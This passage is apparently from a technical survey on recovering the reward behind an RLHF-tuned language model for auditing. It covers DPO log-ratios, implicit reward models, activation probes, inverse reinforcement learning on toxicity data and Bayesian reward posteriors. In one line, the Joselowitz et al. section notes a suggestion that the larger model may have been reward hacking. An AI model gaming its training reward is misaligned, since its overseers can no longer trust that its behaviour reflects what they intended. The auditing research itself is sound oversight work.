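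On Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's output beat the human-written reference about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%, each at its best sampling temperature. The models had at most 6 billion parameters. Rafailov and colleagues compared the methods by text quality and by the reward earned at each KL distance. They did not check how closely the implied reward matched the sentiment classifier, which was the true reward in their sentiment experiment.

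Recovering the reward is unusually direct for a DPO-trained model, because the reward that training fitted to the comparisons is $\beta$ times the log-ratio. It remains uncertain how well that reward represents the people who made the comparisons.

### Learning the log-ratio from text alone

Many commercial models return text without its probabilities. An auditor can still estimate the log-ratio from samples, using the inverse scoring model from the wine-stain example. Given one response from each model, this classifier uses the Bradley-Terry formula to predict which came from the after model.

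To find the best possible scores, consider how a given pair $(y_1, y_2)$ can arise. Either the after model wrote $y_1$ and the before model wrote $y_2$, or the reverse. The two cases have probabilities in the proportion

$$\pi_{\text{after}}(y_1)\,\pi_{\text{before}}(y_2) \;:\; \pi_{\text{before}}(y_1)\,\pi_{\text{after}}(y_2).$$

Dividing the first by the sum of both gives the true chance that $y_1$ is the after model's:

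$$P = \sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y_1)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y_2)}\right).$$

The logistic loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, so the best score is the log-ratio plus any constant that depends only on the prompt. This constant again cancels.

Suppose the pair in the example is responses 3 and 1. The possibility that the after model wrote response 3 has relative weight 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and the possibility that it wrote response 1 has weight 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The classifier should therefore pick response 3 with probability 0.30 / 0.34, or 0.882. The logistic function of the difference between the log-ratios, 2.015, is also 0.882.

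The classifier's figure measures the change in the model's behaviour, not the strength of a preference. At $\beta = 0.1$ the rewards of the two responses differ by only 0.20, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people would choose response 3 just 55% of the time. RLHF with a small $\beta$ can turn such a slight preference into a large change in behaviour.

Accuracy is also a poor guide to whether the classifier has learned the right scores, which depends on whether its probabilities are correct. In the example, even a perfect classifier would identify the after model's text in only 72% of pairs, because both models sometimes give the same response and each sometimes gives the other's most likely response.

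In real text, the same long response almost never appears twice, so the classifier has to generalise from features that responses share. If the after model rarely uses a phrase, a modest sample may not contain it. The scores for responses outside the sample then depend on the classifier's design. A method from February 2026 extends the choice from two candidates to many.

### A token's log-ratio is an advantage

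The log-ratio of a response splits into one number per token. It is tempting to read each number as the reward for that token. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues show that it is something else. Let $s$ be the text so far, $a$ the next token and $s'$ the text with that token added. For an optimal after model,

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s).$$

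The value of an unfinished response, $V(s)$, is the reward still to come if the after model completes it, minus the KL penalties for the remaining tokens. A finished response has a value of zero. The right-hand side is the token's advantage, a standard reinforcement learning measure of how much better an action is than what the agent could expect before taking it.

To see the difference, suppose response 1 in the example is just "No", and responses 2 and 3 both begin with "Yes" but end differently. As in ordinary RLHF, the model receives a reward only at the last token.

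| Token | Before | After | $\beta$ × log-ratio | Reward paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (response 1) | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.092 | −0.092 |
| "Yes" | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.047 | 0 |
| Ending of response 2, after "Yes" | 0.6 | 0.25 | −0.088 | −0.041 |
| Ending of response 3, after "Yes" | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.063 | 0.110 |

Training gave no reward for the word "Yes", but the after model uses it more often because it leads to response 3. Its value of 0.047 appears as a positive score, and the endings that follow it score 0.047 less than the reward they earned in training. The values cancel over each full response, so the scores of "Yes" and the last ending add up to 0.110, the reward that ending earned.

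This is the potential shaping of Ng, Harada and Russell, with the value function as the potential and no discounting. A developer who gave a reward of 0.047 for "Yes" and correspondingly less for the endings would have produced the same tuned model. The token scores therefore show which choices raised the expected reward, but not when the developer gave rewards.

Such scores can still help locate mistakes. Rafailov and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on comparisons between summaries. They took a correct summary of a post about a job interview and introduced two errors, changing a salary offer from 38k to 250k and an "entry level position" to a "management position". The token scores identified both errors and changed little elsewhere, although the training labels compared only whole summaries. They present this as a qualitative finding that needs a larger study.

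Several research groups have also used token log-ratios to transfer the effect of tuning from one model to another. They take the ratios between a tuned model and its untuned version and use them to reweight the next-token probabilities of a different untuned model. In the terms of *From r to Q*, this adds the first pair's advantages to the other model's log-probabilities.

### Where the log-ratio misleads as a score

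All of this assumes an optimal after model. In practice, training adjusts a network's parameters on a limited set of texts, and the log-ratio of any other text depends on how those adjustments carry over to it. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained two kinds of reward model from the same language model, using the same pairs of preferred and rejected responses and the same Bradley-Terry loss. An explicit reward model computes a score by applying an extra layer to the network's internal representation of the text. An implicit one uses $\beta$ times the log-ratio. Earlier work had found that implicit models rank unfamiliar responses less accurately than explicit ones do.

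The clearest experiment used questions about whether the model agrees with a statement. The team wrote four responses that agree and four that disagree, trained the reward models to prefer agreement, and tested them on paraphrases. They repeated this with four language models and three random seeds. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly. On the paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, while the implicit models were right about 2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The implicit models almost always scored disagreement above agreement once the wording changed.

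Razin and colleagues trace the reversal to what a single training step does. In an explicit model, a step raises the score of any response whose internal representation is closer to the preferred response than to the rejected one. Paraphrases have similar representations, so their scores rise together. In an implicit model, the effect also depends on whether the response's tokens match those in the training pair. If training makes "Yes" more likely as an opening, other openings must become less likely, and a natural alternative such as "Absolutely" can lose the most probability. They also prove that in an extreme case, with one-token responses and frozen internal representations, an implicit model's accuracy on tokens absent from training stays at exactly 50% however long training lasts, while an explicit model can do better.

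On larger datasets the gap is smaller and sometimes reverses. The team trained reward models from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and measured how often each reward model ranked the better response first.

| Training data and test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| General chat, similar responses | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat, paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
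| General chat, tested on maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths, similar responses | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths, tested on differently worded maths | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths, tested on chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The log-ratio's weakness is thus specific to changes in wording. It did better than the explicit score when models trained on chat were tested on maths and code. Razin and colleagues leave the explanation to future work.

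They ruled out one popular explanation for the weakness, that an implicit model has the harder job because it must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They trained Pythia-1B to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model told correct routes from incorrect ones in 99.3% of test cases, against 98.0% for the explicit model, yet never produced a correct route itself. This is possible because the log-ratio measures relative change in probability. At $\beta = 0.1$, a response gains 0.1 points when it becomes 2.7 times as likely, but if its original probability was one in a billion billion, the model will still almost never write it.

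These implicit models learned from preference pairs. The study did not test models trained with PPO against a separate reward model, the kind an auditor usually examines. But PPO also changes the probabilities of particular tokens, so a similar problem is plausible. An auditor can reduce the risk by scoring responses that the two models wrote. If a rewritten response gets a much lower log-ratio than the original, that is weak evidence that the training reward would score the rewrite lower.

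Response length also distorts the log-ratio, which is a sum over tokens. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LaSeR* that its absolute size grows in proportion to the number of tokens. They work with models trained to solve maths problems, where an automatic checker gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Wrong solutions tend to be longer than correct ones, so the log-ratio becomes an unreliable guide to correctness.

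This would not happen with an optimal model. With a reward of 0 or 1 and a $\beta$ of 0.1, the log-ratio could take only two values on each prompt, exactly 10 apart, regardless of length. But suppose that training also changes the model's style slightly, which adds an average of 0.02 per token to the log-ratio. A correct solution of 300 tokens then gains 6 from style and a wrong one of 900 tokens gains 18, so the wrong solution scores 2 higher despite the 10 points for correctness. Dividing by the number of tokens removes this effect, but the result no longer follows the formula, because two responses with equal rewards and different lengths would get different scores.

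*LaSeR* avoids the sum by using a single token. It trains the model to rate its own solution through the probability it assigns to an unused special token immediately after the solution. For the Qwen models in the study, this token's log-probability starts near −23. Training aims to raise it to −13 after a correct solution and leave it unchanged after a wrong one. Even at −13, the token's probability is only about two in a million, so it hardly interferes with the model's writing.

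With Qwen2.5-7B, the resulting scores reached an average F1 of 79.6 on five maths benchmarks, where F1 combines accuracy on correct and on incorrect solutions. A 72-billion-parameter reward model scored 80.0 on the same solutions. After ordinary training, the same base model scored 49.2 when prompted to judge its own solutions in words. Yang and colleagues did not include the whole-response log-ratio in that comparison, so it does not measure how much length bias lowers F1. Their method also has to be applied during training, so it can't help someone who receives a finished model.

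The scores of individual tokens are even less reliable. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines models that learn a log-ratio from final outcomes and then use its parts to score the steps of a solution. Training constrains only the total, and many ways of dividing it among the tokens fit the outcomes equally well. A token can therefore get a high score merely because correct solutions share its formatting.

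To fix this, they keep the log-ratio but train it on every unfinished solution. At each token, they average the log-ratios so far and push this average up if the solution eventually succeeded and down if it failed. A correct first step in a failed solution gets the wrong label, but across many attempts the score comes to reflect how often a given beginning leads to success. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the faulty step in a chain of reasoning, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way reached an F1 of 39.1, compared with 27.8 when trained with DPO and 25.4 when trained on final outcomes alone. Choosing the best of several complete answers improved much less, from 25.1% and 26.3% with the other two methods to 28.1%. This smaller gain would be expected if the scores for complete answers were already more reliable than the scores for their parts.

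Gao and colleagues conclude that the problem comes from what the ratio is trained to represent, not from the ratio itself. Ordinary RLHF gives its reward at the end of the response, so an auditor who splits such a model's log-ratio into token scores faces the same ambiguity and has no outcome labels to reduce it.

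## The first recoveries from language models, 2022 to 2025

Researchers first extracted rewards from text models to train better ones. *Teacher Forcing Recovers Reward Functions for Text Generation* (Hao, Liu and Mou, 2022) derived a reward for each step of a text from a model trained by ordinary next-token prediction, then used that reward for further training. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier and colleagues, 2024) noted that most language model training imitates examples one token at a time, and instead extracted a reward and optimised whole sequences against it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment* (2026) extends this work to safety data. Its method infers a separate reward model for each of seven categories of harm, then adjusts the rewards for difficulty while training the language model.

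A reward of this kind succeeds if it produces a better model, even if it doesn't match any reward a developer used before. But an auditor needs a reward that matches the one used in training, including its flaws.

### Looking for the reward inside the network

In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues looked for traces of the reward in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The paper first appeared in October 2023 and was published at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. In an earlier version, they called what they were looking for an "implicit reward model", but they renamed it a "learned feedback pattern" in the conference version. They define this as the differences in activations that training causes and that improve the model's performance on the training objective. The new term implies less,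 because an implicit reward model would be something inside the network that scores text, whereas a learned feedback pattern could simply make cheerful words easier to produce.

In the main task, three small open models (Pythia-70m, Pythia-160m and GPT-Neo-125m) continued film reviews and were trained with PPO on a reward computed from VADER, a sentiment dictionary in which each word's score, between −4 and +4, is the average of ten human ratings. The reward for a text was the sum of its words' scores divided by 5, limited to between −10 and +10. "Great" has a score of 3.1, so it added 0.62 points. This reward is unusually good for checking a recovered reward, because the value it assigns to every word is known.

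The recovery had five steps:

1. For each layer, measure how far the parameters moved between the before and after models, and keep the five layers that moved most. The team used only the part of each layer called the multilayer perceptron (MLP). The chosen layers were mostly the deepest ones. Pythia-70m has six layers in all, so the selection left out only one.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on the after model's activations in each of these layers. This is a second network that reconstructs the activations from a set of features, with a penalty that keeps most features at zero for any given text. The features are usually easier to interpret than raw activations.
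3. Take film reviews that contain a VADER word and swap in other words to make triples, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful".
4. Measure the distance between the activations for "great" and "okay", and between those for "awful" and "okay". Put a minus sign in front of the second distance and rescale both to the range of the reward.
5. Fit a linear regression, called a probe, that predicts these signed distances from the activations. Compare its predictions with the VADER scores.

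A distance has no sign of its own. The minus sign in step 4 comes from the researchers, who know that "awful" is negative.

They compared the two sets of scores with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of items, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and 0 if they are unrelated. They also counted how often the probe gave a word the correct sign.

| Model | Kendall's tau with VADER | p-value | Positive words with correct sign | Negative words with correct sign |
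|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.042 | 0.26 | 81.4% | 92.2% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.093 | 0.014 | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.023 | 0.48 | 76.4% | 84.2% |

Marks and colleagues call the result for Pythia-160m strongly significant. The low p-value suggests that the correlation isn't zero, but it is very small. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.093 means that the probe orders about 55% of word pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

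They attribute the weak rankings partly to the difficulty of estimating a value for each word, and cite the signs as evidence that the probes found something. But the two results are hard to reconcile. With equal numbers of positive and negative words, the sign rates for Pythia-70m would produce a tau of about 0.37 even if the probe ordered words of the same sign at random, yet the reported tau is 0.042. The sign rates and the reported tau could both be right if the words in the tau calculation were mostly of one sign, and the team describes its training data for the probes as highly imbalanced.

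Two other tasks used DPO, one with preference pairs that favoured helpful and harmless answers and one with pairs that favoured toxic answers. These tasks added Google's Gemma-2b to the three smaller models, and the probe only classified texts as positive or negative. Meta's Llama 3 8B graded existing answers for toxicity, danger and bias, and the team used the grades to generate positive, neutral and negative rewrites. The probe's accuracy was between 99.9% and 100% on the helpfulness task and between 99.8% and 99.9% on the toxicity task.

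We can learn little about the reward from these near-perfect scores. In the toxicity task the team swapped the positive and negative labels, because that training rewarded toxicity. A classifier separates two groups of texts equally well whichever group we call positive, so an auditor who didn't know the purpose of the training could not use the probe to tell whether the training had favoured or discouraged toxicity.

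The study also lacks a control that could link the probes' results to RLHF. Its baseline was a regression with random weights. A probe trained on the model before RLHF would be more informative, because that model very probably already represented "great" and "awful" differently. The study comes closest to this comparison with a sample of 50 autoencoder features from a version of Pythia-70m trained with another sentiment reward. GPT-4 described 21 of them as detecting opinions or reviews of films, compared with 13 in the untuned model. Marks and colleagues caution that the sample contained only film reviews, which could skew the descriptions, and that the counts don't show that the model had internalised the reward.

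The VADER probes were also checked in two other ways. Features that GPT-4 judged relevant to the task were active in 14% to 20% of the inputs for which the probe predicted strong positive feedback, while the average feature was active in 4% to 9%. Removing the relevant features lowered the average reward of Pythia-160m's output from 1.95 to 1.69 and that of Pythia-70m's from 2.07 to 1.96, but left GPT-Neo's unchanged at 1.43. So some of the features affect the behaviour that training rewarded, at least in the Pythia models.

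For Pythia-160m, the probe's errors were smaller on words that the tuned model produced more often, as we would expect if the model learned little about words it rarely produced during training.

### A small recovery with adjectives

Joselowitz and colleagues worked from text instead of activations. They released their study in October 2024 and published a revised version at the 2025 Conference on Language Modeling. They describe it as the first attempt to extract a reward from an RLHF-tuned language model using only the model's outputs.

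The revised version includes a demonstration small enough to check word by word. A language model completes 250 prompts with adjectives. The training reward is +0.5 for an adjective on a non-toxic list, −0.5 for one on a toxic list, −0.3 if both kinds appear and 0 if neither does. Random noise of up to 0.2 in either direction is added to every reward except the zero, to keep the model from collapsing onto a few words. RLHF had a drastic effect on the 500 adjectives that the team counted before and after it:

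| Adjective | Training reward, without noise | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the non-toxic list | +0.5 | 217 | 499 |
| On neither list | 0 | 132 | 1 |
| On the toxic list | −0.5 | 151 | 0 |

The tuned model avoided unlisted words almost as completely as toxic ones, even though their rewards differed by half a point. It produced one unlisted word and no toxic ones, which is too little data to recover that difference. It also used only 31 different non-toxic adjectives, down from 50. Apart from noise, the reward did not favour any of these adjectives over the others, so a method that attributes every change in probability to the reward would find preferences that the designers never included.

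To recover the reward, the team paired non-toxic outputs from the model after tuning with toxic outputs from the model before tuning. This left out the 217 non-toxic adjectives and 132 unlisted adjectives that the model produced before tuning.

The recovered reward had a precision of 0.75 (the share of its positive classifications that were correct), a recall of 0.90 (the share of actual positives that it found) and a Kendall's tau of 0.40. An appendix instead gives 0.73 for precision and 0.92 for recall. If the team computed tau against the noisy rewards, 0.40 is better than it looks, because the noise puts the words within each list in random order. Even a perfect classifier would then reach only about 0.5 on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic sentences.

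### The main toxicity experiment

In the larger experiment, Joselowitz and colleagues used PPO to train Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters to write less toxic text. The models had already had supervised training on Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. The training reward came from a RoBERTa model fine-tuned as a toxicity classifier on the Jigsaw dataset of online comments, which people had labeled for toxicity. The team took 1,000 toxic and 1,000 non-toxic comments from the same dataset and split each into a prompt and a target output.

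The recovered reward model has the architecture of the base language model, with a linear scoring layer on top. It learns to score the non-toxic text in each pair higher. In the 2025 version, its accuracy reached 84.15% with the 70M model and 88.52% with the 410M model.

The effect of model size is unclear. In the 2024 version, the smaller model did better (80.40% against 78.20%), and the team suggested that reward hacking by the more capable model might be part of the reason. In the revised version, the larger model did better.

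They also ran a retraining test with the recovered reward and compared the toxicity of the resulting models. One measure used the Jigsaw comments and the other two used RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of prompts for testing how readily a model produces toxic text. The 2024 figures were:

| Model | Training | Toxicity ratio, Jigsaw | Mean toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Toxicity probability, RealToxicityPrompts |
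|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | Before RLHF | 0.0559 | 0.157 | 12.38% |
| 70M | Original reward | 0.0358 | 0.110 | 4.13% |
| 70M | Recovered reward | 0.0264 | 0.081 | 3.49% |
| 410M | Before RLHF | 0.0677 | 0.255 | 23.65% |
| 410M | Original reward | 0.0584 | 0.252 | 23.49% |
| 410M | Recovered reward | 0.0625 | 0.265 | 24.71% |

For the 70M model, the recovered reward reduced toxicity more than the original did, and the new model overshot the after model on all three measures. That is good for someone who wants a less toxic model, but a retraining test is meant to check whether the new model behaves like the after model. Toxicity is also only one aspect of behaviour, and any decent toxicity classifier, even one unconnected to the RLHF run, might have passed the same test. A comparison with such a classifier would have shown how much the recovered reward depended on the after model.

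The 410M results are weaker. Joselowitz and colleagues' claim that the model trained on the recovered reward still outperformed the pre-RLHF model holds only on the Jigsaw measure. On RealToxicityPrompts, it was slightly more toxic than the pre-RLHF model. The original RLHF had lowered the toxicity probability by only 0.16 percentage points. Differences this small could easily depend on the random seed, and for the 2025 version the team repeated the retraining test over 15 seeds.

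The revised study adds a condition called "poor RLHF", in which training left the toxicity scores of most samples nearly unchanged. In an error analysis on held-out comments, the reward models recovered from these runs did much worse than the "good" ones. The overall accuracies below follow from the two rates if the test set contains equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments.

| Recovered reward model | Non-toxic comments classified correctly | Toxic comments classified correctly | Overall accuracy |
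|---|---|---|---|
| 70M, good RLHF | 99.2% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| 410M, good RLHF | 74.0% | 95.2% | 84.6% |
| 70M, poor RLHF | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |
| 410M, poor RLHF | 97.6% | 18.4% | 58.0% |

The accuracies for good RLHF are lower than the headline figures, by almost ten points for the 70M model, possibly because the two sets of figures come from different runs. The average rewards the team reports fit these rates only if their printed order is swapped, which suggests a labelling error.

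It makes sense that the method fails after poor RLHF, because a reward that had almost no effect on behaviour leaves almost nothing to recover. The contrast between good and poor RLHF would then be evidence that the recovered reward depends on what training did to the model, but only if the texts in the good condition also came from the trained models.

### Model outputs or labelled comments?

Joselowitz and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they generated paired samples from the two models, using prompts from the Jigsaw comments and a temperature of zero, at which a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

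Other details suggest that the training examples were the human-written comments themselves. The error analysis counts exactly 750 toxic and 750 non-toxic training examples, each with a true label, and elsewhere the team refers to a pool of 1,500. With a test set of 500, that would make up the 2,000 comments they had selected from Jigsaw. The test examples in an appendix are comments by Wikipedia editors, with spelling mistakes and arguments about page deletions. The revised text also uses the phrase "perfect demonstrations", which doesn't fit the actual outputs of either Pythia model.

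The toxicity figures make the first account even less plausible. At a temperature of zero, the before model gives one output per prompt, or 2,000 in total. If the toxicity ratio is the share of outputs that are toxic, as its name suggests, about 110 of the 70M model's outputs and 135 of the 410M model's would be toxic, so neither model could have supplied 750 toxic examples from these prompts.

The main experiment therefore most likely used labelled comments in place of model outputs. If so, the toxic comments stand in for a model that writes only toxic text before RLHF, and the non-toxic comments for the same model after RLHF has removed all toxicity. This can be a reasonable simulation of RLHF that has worked perfectly. But the reward model would then have learned to classify toxicity from human labels, and would have learned the same thing if nobody had run RLHF.

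The shared data makes this problem worse, because the classifier used as the training reward also learned from Jigsaw. jaredjoss's model card for *pythia 410m roberta lr 8e7 kl 01 steps 12000 rlhf model* lists the same selection of comments as the data for the RLHF run. Two classifiers trained on labels from one dataset will agree on many cases, even if neither influenced the other.

Under this reading, the poor RLHF condition matters more. Joselowitz and colleagues describe its demonstrations as the output of a poorly trained model, so it may be the only part of the larger experiment in which the method had to learn from real before and after texts. Accuracy in that condition was 50% and 58%. Since the RLHF was weak by design, these results don't show how the method would perform on the outputs of a well-trained model. The adjective demonstration is still the better evidence that the method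 can work on real outputs, although it used only a simple reward and outputs selected based on their toxicity.

### Agreement with the labels and with the reward

The headline accuracies measure how well the recovered reward predicts whether a comment is toxic. An auditor needs to compare the recovered reward with the training reward, including the training reward's mistakes. The error analysis of the 410M model allows this comparison.

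The recovered reward was right on 84.6% of the test comments. On 14.6% it was right and the training reward was wrong, so both were right on 70.0%. The two agreed on 72.0%, so both were wrong on 2.0%. The training reward was therefore wrong on 16.6% of comments, slightly more often than the recovered reward that was supposed to reconstruct it. The recovered reward shared only about one in eight of the training reward's errors.

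The recovered model got some cases right that the original model got wrong. These cases are failures of reconstruction, because a faithful copy would have made the same mistakes. Joselowitz and colleagues see them as a sign of enhanced capability, which they would be if the goal were to build a toxicity classifier. We would expect this pattern if the recovered model had learned from human labels.

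An agreement of 72.0% is also not much higher than a model can get by classifying every comment as non-toxic. The 70M model from the poor RLHF condition does this, and it agrees with the training reward 64.2% of the time.

Part of the disagreement could come from the choice of threshold. About 36% of the comments count as toxic under the training reward and about 61% under the recovered reward, with zero as the threshold for the recovered scores. But training on score differences doesn't determine where zero should be, so a different threshold might bring the two closer together.

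Rank correlations avoid this problem because they don't depend on a threshold. In the 2024 version, the team used Kendall's tau and two other correlation measures to compare the 70M model's recovered scores with the training reward over 30 passes through the data. All three remained low and unstable while accuracy rose. The team concluded that correlation alone isn't enough to judge a recovered reward. Alternatively, the model may have been getting better at detecting toxicity without getting much closer to the training reward.

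The recovered 410M reward can tell polite comments from abusive ones, but it doesn't order polite comments as the training reward does. The training reward gave two polite comments about Wikipedia procedures almost identical scores, 5.21 and 5.23, while the recovered reward gave them 18.28 and 3.44. Removing an insult from the end of a short comment raised the training reward from 1.28 to 4.13, but raised the recovered 70M reward only from 1.37 to 1.39.

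### A loss without a minimum

Let $x$ be the score of the non-toxic text minus the score of the toxic one. The printed loss is $-x$ for a pair in the right order and $-2x$ for a pair in the wrong order.

A pair in the wrong order with a gap of 3 adds 6 to the loss, and a pair in the right order with the same gap subtracts 3. This asymmetry gives the reward model's mistakes more weight in training. But the loss keeps falling as the gap grows in the right direction, so it has no minimum. If a model has gaps of 4 and −1 on two pairs, its total loss is −4 + 2 = −2. Doubling every score lowers the total to −4, and multiplying every score by 100 lowers it to −200, although the ranking hasn't changed.

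Classical maximum-margin methods keep the scores from growing without bound by limiting the length of the weight vector. A margin can also do this if the loss stops falling once the gap between scores is large enough. The training details in the 2025 version mention margins of 5 and 10, but the printed formula contains none, so a reader can't tell which loss produced the results. Without a bound, the size of the scores depends largely on when training stops. With the logistic loss and enough data, the scores instead settle at the log-ratio.

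The arbitrary zero point may also explain some of the odd results after poor RLHF. The 70M reward model gave every printed example a score between about 422 and 429, so a threshold of zero classified them all as non-toxic. Joselowitz and colleagues describe its scores for toxic and non-toxic comments as well separated, with the toxic ones closer to zero. If that is right, a higher threshold would have separated many of them, and the reported 0% on toxic comments is due more to the threshold than to the scores. The printed examples don't show this separation, though. A polite note about page deletion scored 424.2, and an obscene complaint about an article scored 425.7.

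The stated algorithm is another source of doubt. It is Abbeel and Ng's loop, which tests each guess at the reward by generating new behaviour. But Joselowitz and colleagues explain elsewhere that they compared one fixed set of texts from each side, because generating new text in every round would take too much computation.

Using a fixed set of pairs is a sensible shortcut, but it removes the step that can expose a wrong reward. If the non-toxic texts also happen to be longer, for example, a reward for length would separate them from the toxic ones. In the full loop, a model trained on this reward would write long and possibly toxic text, and the next round would have to find a reward that ranks such text below the expert's. Without these rounds, nothing forces the correction, and the proof that the classical loop ends with a policy close to the expert's doesn't apply. The retraining test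 partly makes up for this by using the recovered reward to produce new behaviour, but the team did not use that behaviour to revise the reward.

### Sixty different rewards

Repeating the extraction with the same settings gave very different results. In the 2024 version, accuracy ranged from below 30% to above 80% for the 70M model and from about 30% to 70% for the 410M model. Joselowitz and colleagues attributed this to non-identifiability, which they listed among the approach's challenges. In the 2025 version, which has 60 differing reward models, they presented non-identifiability as a strength.

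There is a case for this view, because if many rewards explain the same behaviour, an auditor can learn more from a set of them than from any single one. Features that all the rewards share are probably supported by the evidence, while those that vary are uncertain. The team's earlier suggestion to use ensembles or multiple runs has the same rationale.

But that reasoning only works if every reward in the set explains the behaviour about equally well. Non-identifiability, as Skalse and colleagues studied it, concerns rewards that fit the data equally well even with unlimited samples. Rewards with accuracies of 30% and 80% on the same comments don't fit equally well. An arbitrary threshold can't account for the worst runs either, since a perfect ranking with a badly placed threshold still gets at least 50% on a balanced test. A run with an accuracy below 30% must have scored many toxic comments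 above non-toxic ones, and such a reward doesn't explain why a model became less toxic. Much of the variation therefore seems to come from unstable training, which better optimisation could reduce, though it wouldn't remove non-identifiability.

The instability also makes the method harder for an auditor to use. In 2024 the team found its best reward models only after many attempts, saw no consistent pattern in which attempts succeeded and had no guarantee that the procedure would converge. The team could identify the best models because it had the toxicity labels. An auditor examining a model with an unknown reward would have no such labels and could not tell from the extraction alone which of the conflicting rewards to trust. In October 2025, *The Alignment Auditor*, from the same research group, criticised methods that return a single "overconfident" estimate and proposed inferring a probability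 distribution over rewards.

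## October 2025: measuring the ambiguity and learning from the failures

In October 2025, the Imperial College London group proposed two ways to handle conflicting rewards, one of them in *The Alignment Auditor*. The other still returns a single reward, but focuses training on the comparisons that this reward gets wrong or nearly wrong.

### A probability for every reward

*The Alignment Auditor* builds on Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Ramachandran and Amir introduced the method in 2007, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, because a typical problem contains too little information to determine a single reward function. In their example, an agent keeps returning to one state, from which it randomly either stays or moves to one of two others. Its behaviour is consistent with valuing any of the three states.

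Their method starts with a prior, a probability for each possible reward $R$ before anyone observes the agent. It also needs a model of how the agent acts, for which they use Boltzmann rationality. The probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$ is proportional to $e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a,R)}$, where $Q^*$ is the discounted reward that the agent can collect by taking $a$ and acting optimally afterwards. The number $\alpha$ expresses how competent we think the agent is. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior, the probability of each reward after observing actions $a_1, \dots, a_k$ in states $s_1, \dots, s_k$:

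$$P(R \mid \text{observations}) \;\propto\; P(R)\,\prod_{i=1}^{k} P(a_i \mid s_i, R).$$

Suppose that rewards A and B are equally likely at first, and that each of three observed actions is twice as probable under A as under B. The odds are then 8 to 1 in favor of A, so A has a probability of 89% and B has 11%. A method that returns only one reward would leave out B.

Ramachandran and Amir proved that when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a prior that expects most states to have rewards near zero. The preference that Ng and Russell added to choose among rewards therefore acts as a prior. Ramachandran and Amir recommend using the posterior's average reward instead of its most probable one, because the posterior usually has several peaks and the highest may not be representative. They also proved that the best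 policy for the average reward minimizes the expected loss over the posterior.

Evaluating each candidate reward takes a lot of computation because it requires finding the optimal policy for that reward. Their algorithm takes a random walk through the possible rewards and updates the previous policy when it is no longer optimal, which usually takes only a few steps. On random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, their estimates were substantially closer to the true reward than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm. In the one-step view of a language model, there is no planning, so the value of a response is its reward and this extra computation is unnecessary.

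### From pairs of texts to a distribution

*The Alignment Auditor*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, applies the idea to language models. It gives a response $o$ the score

$$R_\theta(o) = \theta \cdot \phi(o),$$

where $\phi(o)$ is a list of features and $\theta$ holds one weight for each. The features are the language model's own internal representation of the text, averaged over its tokens. The team rescales them using the training texts and then keeps them fixed, so only the weights remain to be inferred.

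The prior for each weight is a Gaussian centred on zero. The evidence consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, $o^+$ from the after model and $o^-$ from the before model, and the likelihood is the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(o^+ \text{ preferred to } o^- \mid \theta) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,\theta \cdot [\phi(o^+) - \phi(o^-)]\big).$$

The label depends only on which model wrote the text, as in the classifier that learns the log-ratio. The group's earlier study selected its pairs by toxicity, so this labeling gives a better test of what an outsider could recover.

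The exact posterior has no simple formula. The team therefore uses variational inference, which searches a family of simple distributions for the closest match. Here the family gives each weight its own Gaussian, independent of all the others, with a mean $\mu_j$ and a variance $\sigma_j^2$. An optimiser adjusts these numbers to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log P(\text{pairs} \mid \theta)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,\text{prior}\big).$$

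The first term is higher when the weights correctly predict which model wrote each text. The second term penalizes moving away from the prior, and plays the same role as the KL penalty in RLHF.

The team splits the pairs into five equal rounds, takes 3,000 optimisation steps in each, and uses the posterior from one round as the prior for the next. After every round, they compute the log-determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix. For independent Gaussians, this is the sum of the logarithms of their variances, so it falls as the distribution narrows. *The Alignment Auditor* calls this narrowing "posterior contraction" and treats it as a measure of how much non-identifiability remains.

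### Noise in the data and doubt about the reward

A distribution over rewards also separates two reasons for an uncertain prediction. Suppose the average prediction is 50%. Every reward in the posterior may give 50%, so the pair is evenly matched and more data won't help. Or half of the rewards may give 95% and the other half 5%, so we don't know which reward is right and more data could settle it.

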